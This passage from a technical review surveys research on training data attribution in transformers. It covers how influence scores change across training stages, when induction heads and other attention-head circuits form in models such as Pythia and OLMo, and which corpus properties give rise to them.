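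An exact account of one training run does not predict the result of another. In the one-weight model, the decomposition gives 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, which add up to the final output of 0.75, but removing A lowers the output by only 0.25. Eichin and colleagues found the same weakness when they retrained an image classifier on random halves of its data. Their scores had a correlation of 0.06 with the results, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK. The researchers state that the scores are not causal. The scores for weights did better in a pruning test, where keeping only the highest-scoring 1 to 30 percent of an image model's weights gave accuracy similar to that of a standard pruning method that retrains the model as it removes weights.

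The main case study was grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. The one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It had memorised its 4,000 training sums by about step 800 and answered all the test sums correctly at step 1,939. For each layer and stage of training, the decomposition shows which training sums affected which test answers. Soon after memorisation, a training sum in the output layer mainly influenced test sums whose answers differed from its own by a multiple of 2. This repeating pattern later grew longer and smoother.

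The scores also suggested that the middle of the network learned a reusable representation of the numbers before the outer layers adapted to it. To test this, the researchers copied the attention layer and the first MLP matrix from the finished model into a new model whose other weights were random. The new model learned to answer unseen sums within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation stage. This is good evidence that the copied weights carry the ability, but it doesn't show which training sums produced it, since the researchers did not retrain without the highest-scoring sums.

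The full decomposition has an entry for every combination of step, weight, example and output, so it quickly becomes too large to store. For the language model EuroLLM-1.7B, Eichin and colleagues therefore added up the examples' gradients before comparing them with the test gradients. They simulated one training step at each of 37 public checkpoints, using a batch of 3,072 sequences. The scores reproduced the resulting changes in loss with an average error of less than 0.01 percent. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came through the MLP layers, and after that the attention layers contributed more. These results cover only the 37 simulated steps and leave out the thousands of real steps between the checkpoints.

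| Method | Examples | Steps | Components | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Separate | Summed | Summed | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning only |
| Chen and colleagues' head-level scores | Separate | Scored within a chosen window | One head at a time | OLMo-2-7B |
| ExPLAIND, full version | Separate | Separate | Separate | One-layer transformer |
| ExPLAIND, reduced version | Summed | 37 checkpoints | Separate | EuroLLM-1.7B |

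Only the full version of ExPLAIND has joined example, step and component in one account, and only in very small models.

### Influence that rises, falls and changes sign

A training example's total influence can hide how its influence changed during training. If a text raises the log-probability of a completion by 0.3 in one stage and lowers it by 0.3 in another, its total influence is zero. That total may correctly predict the text's effect on the finished model, but it would give the false impression that the text never mattered. Lee and colleagues point out this problem in TracIn and SOURCE, and instead measure influence separately at successive checkpoints.

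They use the Bayesian influence function, in which a positive covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ means that more training on one helps with the other. Suppose the model is passing from stage $U$ to stage $V$, so that some of the sampled copies are in each. The covariance then has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j\mid\text{stage})\big]}_{\text{within stages}} + \underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between stages}}$$

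Here $\pi$ is the share of copies in a stage and $\mu$ is an example's average loss there. Suppose moving to stage $V$ lowers the loss on $i$ by 1 and raises the loss on $j$ by 0.4. With half the copies in each stage, the second part is $0.5\times0.5\times1\times(-0.4)=-0.1$, so training on example $i$ tends to raise the loss on example $j$. With 95 percent of the copies in one stage, the second part shrinks to $-0.019$. Influence can therefore peak during a transition and change sign. This prediction is about Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the theory linking it to ordinary training.

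They tested the prediction on a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one species from another. The dog example helped the network learn the sparrow while it was learning about animals in general, but made the sparrow harder to learn once the network had to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example produced the same pattern, as did a separate mathematical derivation. The sampled scores are weaker evidence, because they displayed the sampling settings that best matched the retraining.

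Another experiment tested the timing directly by removing the dog example for 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data, starting at different points. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. Both points matched extremes in the influence curve. The researchers measured the effect only during the removal, so the experiment does not show whether it lasted.

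One study of Pythia-14M grouped tokens by their role in the text. Tokens that complete a repeated pattern began to influence one another more strongly around step 128. This influence grew for about 30,000 steps and then declined, which matches an earlier finding by Tigges and colleagues that Pythia's induction circuit rises and then declines. Opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training but soon began to interfere with each other. The researchers also trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. The influence between repeated strings rose sharply as the induction heads formed, but the heads' own scores started to rise slightly earlier, so the influence did not give advance warning of the transition.

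These curves may include checkpoints from before the model was trained on the text. Influence at such a checkpoint measures how training on the text at that point would change the model. If the text was used in training only once, at step 500, its direct effect occurred then, whatever its influence at step 5,000. A change in how the model responds to the same kind of text would also be consistent with induction heads growing abruptly while influential texts appear at a steady rate.

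To test this on a language model, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps. In separate runs, they weighted the loss on induction tokens four times as heavily during a single 500-step window. All runs had the same starting weights and data order.

| Start of the window | Effect on the induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Formed later, or never became stable |
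| Step 2,000 | Formed at about the usual time |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 |
| No extra weight | Formed around step 7,000 |

The delay from the early windows is surprising, because the circuit formed sooner when Wang and Murfet gave such tokens quadruple weight throughout training, including the early steps. Early emphasis may delay the circuit only if the emphasis then stops. More runs from different random starts would show whether the delay is real.

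### What the corpus must contain

Timing matters only if the training data can produce the circuit at all. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) looked for the property of a corpus that makes induction heads appear. They also studied function vectors and the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablation.

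They trained small transformers on two artificial corpora with the same surface statistics. In the first corpus, a hidden topic for the whole sequence shaped the hidden state of each segment, and certain tokens depended on both the topic and the state. Predicting those tokens well required combining clues from several segments. The second corpus had no shared topic, so other segments offered no useful clues. All three phenomena were significantly stronger in the model trained on the first corpus.

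In a larger comparison, all three emerged in a model trained on text generated by nested grammatical rules and across the checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural language. They did not emerge in a model trained on text in which each token depended only on the few before it. Looking further back would barely improve that model's predictions, so training does little to encourage copying.

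This claim is about whole corpora and does not identify the examples that produced any particular head. Rohweder and colleagues also prove that a model must combine evidence from separate parts of the text to predict the first kind of corpus well. Induction heads are one way to do that, but the proof does not rule out others.

### Heads that matter before or after their pattern appears

Researchers need to know when a component, such as an attention head, formed so they can choose which training steps to search for influential examples. They usually judge this by the head's attention pattern, but *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) found that the pattern can appear before or long after a head becomes important.

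Xu studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP weights. In each model, Xu identified the heads that had a recognisable role at the end of training, then measured how much more attention they paid at earlier checkpoints to their eventual target than to random positions. Xu counted a pattern as established if this ratio was at least 30. Xu then set the heads' outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size.

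The table shows some of the results. First-token heads attend mainly to the first token of the text. The last two columns give the change caused by the ablation, in standard deviations from the average of the random sets. If the model needs a set of heads, the accuracy value should be negative and the loss value positive.

| Checkpoint | Tokens seen | Heads | Attention ratio | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
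| Pythia, step 256 | 0.5 billion | First-token | 1.0 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| Pythia, step 512 | 1 billion | Previous-token | 74 | +1.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia, step 3,000 | 6 billion | First-token | 8.7 | −8.0 | +3.5 |
| OLMo, step 1,000 | 2 billion | First-token | 0.6 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| OLMoE, step 5,000 | 20 billion | First-token | 4.6 | −8.4 | +2.4 |
| OLMoE, step 100,000 | 419 billion | First-token | 29.6 | −6.1 | −0.1 |
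| OLMoE, step 200,000 | 838 billion | First-token | 187 | −5.8 | −0.1 |

In OLMo, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token lowered accuracy even when they still attended slightly less to it than to random positions. In Pythia, the previous-token heads had a clear attention pattern by step 512, but removing them reduced the loss. Xu concludes that pattern and function are separate properties, because either can appear first. If attention were merely a less sensitive measure of a head's importance, the pattern would always appear after the function.

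Another possible explanation for the first-token result is that the heads did a different useful job early on and began attending to the first token later. Xu chose the heads by their final role, and the ablation measured next-token prediction, not whether the heads performed that role. The OLMo result also rests on accuracy alone, since ablating the chosen heads changed the loss no more than ablating random heads did. Five random sets give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the value of −6.1 is less conclusive than it looks.

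The previous-token result fits what is known about the induction circuit. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear in Pythia models only around step 1,000, so at step 512 there were probably no induction heads to use the previous-token heads' output. Xu does not commit to an explanation, and tested previous-token heads in this way only in Pythia.

Choosing a formation window by attention can lead data attribution to score the wrong texts. In OLMoE, removing these heads already hurt the model at 20 billion tokens, while the attention ratio rises sixfold between 419 and 838 billion. Removing them did about as much damage after that rise as before. Texts from the later window could explain why the pattern sharpened, but not how the heads first became useful. For Pythia's previous-token heads, a window that ended when the pattern was established would miss the later steps in which the rest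 of the circuit came to depend on them.

Both prefix matching and ablation support Chen and colleagues' training window for the induction head in Pythia-14M. Xu did not test induction heads across checkpoints. Researchers could repeat such an ablation at every checkpoint without retraining the model. They could then define one window for the attention pattern and another for the head's effect on the output, and compare which texts score highest in each.
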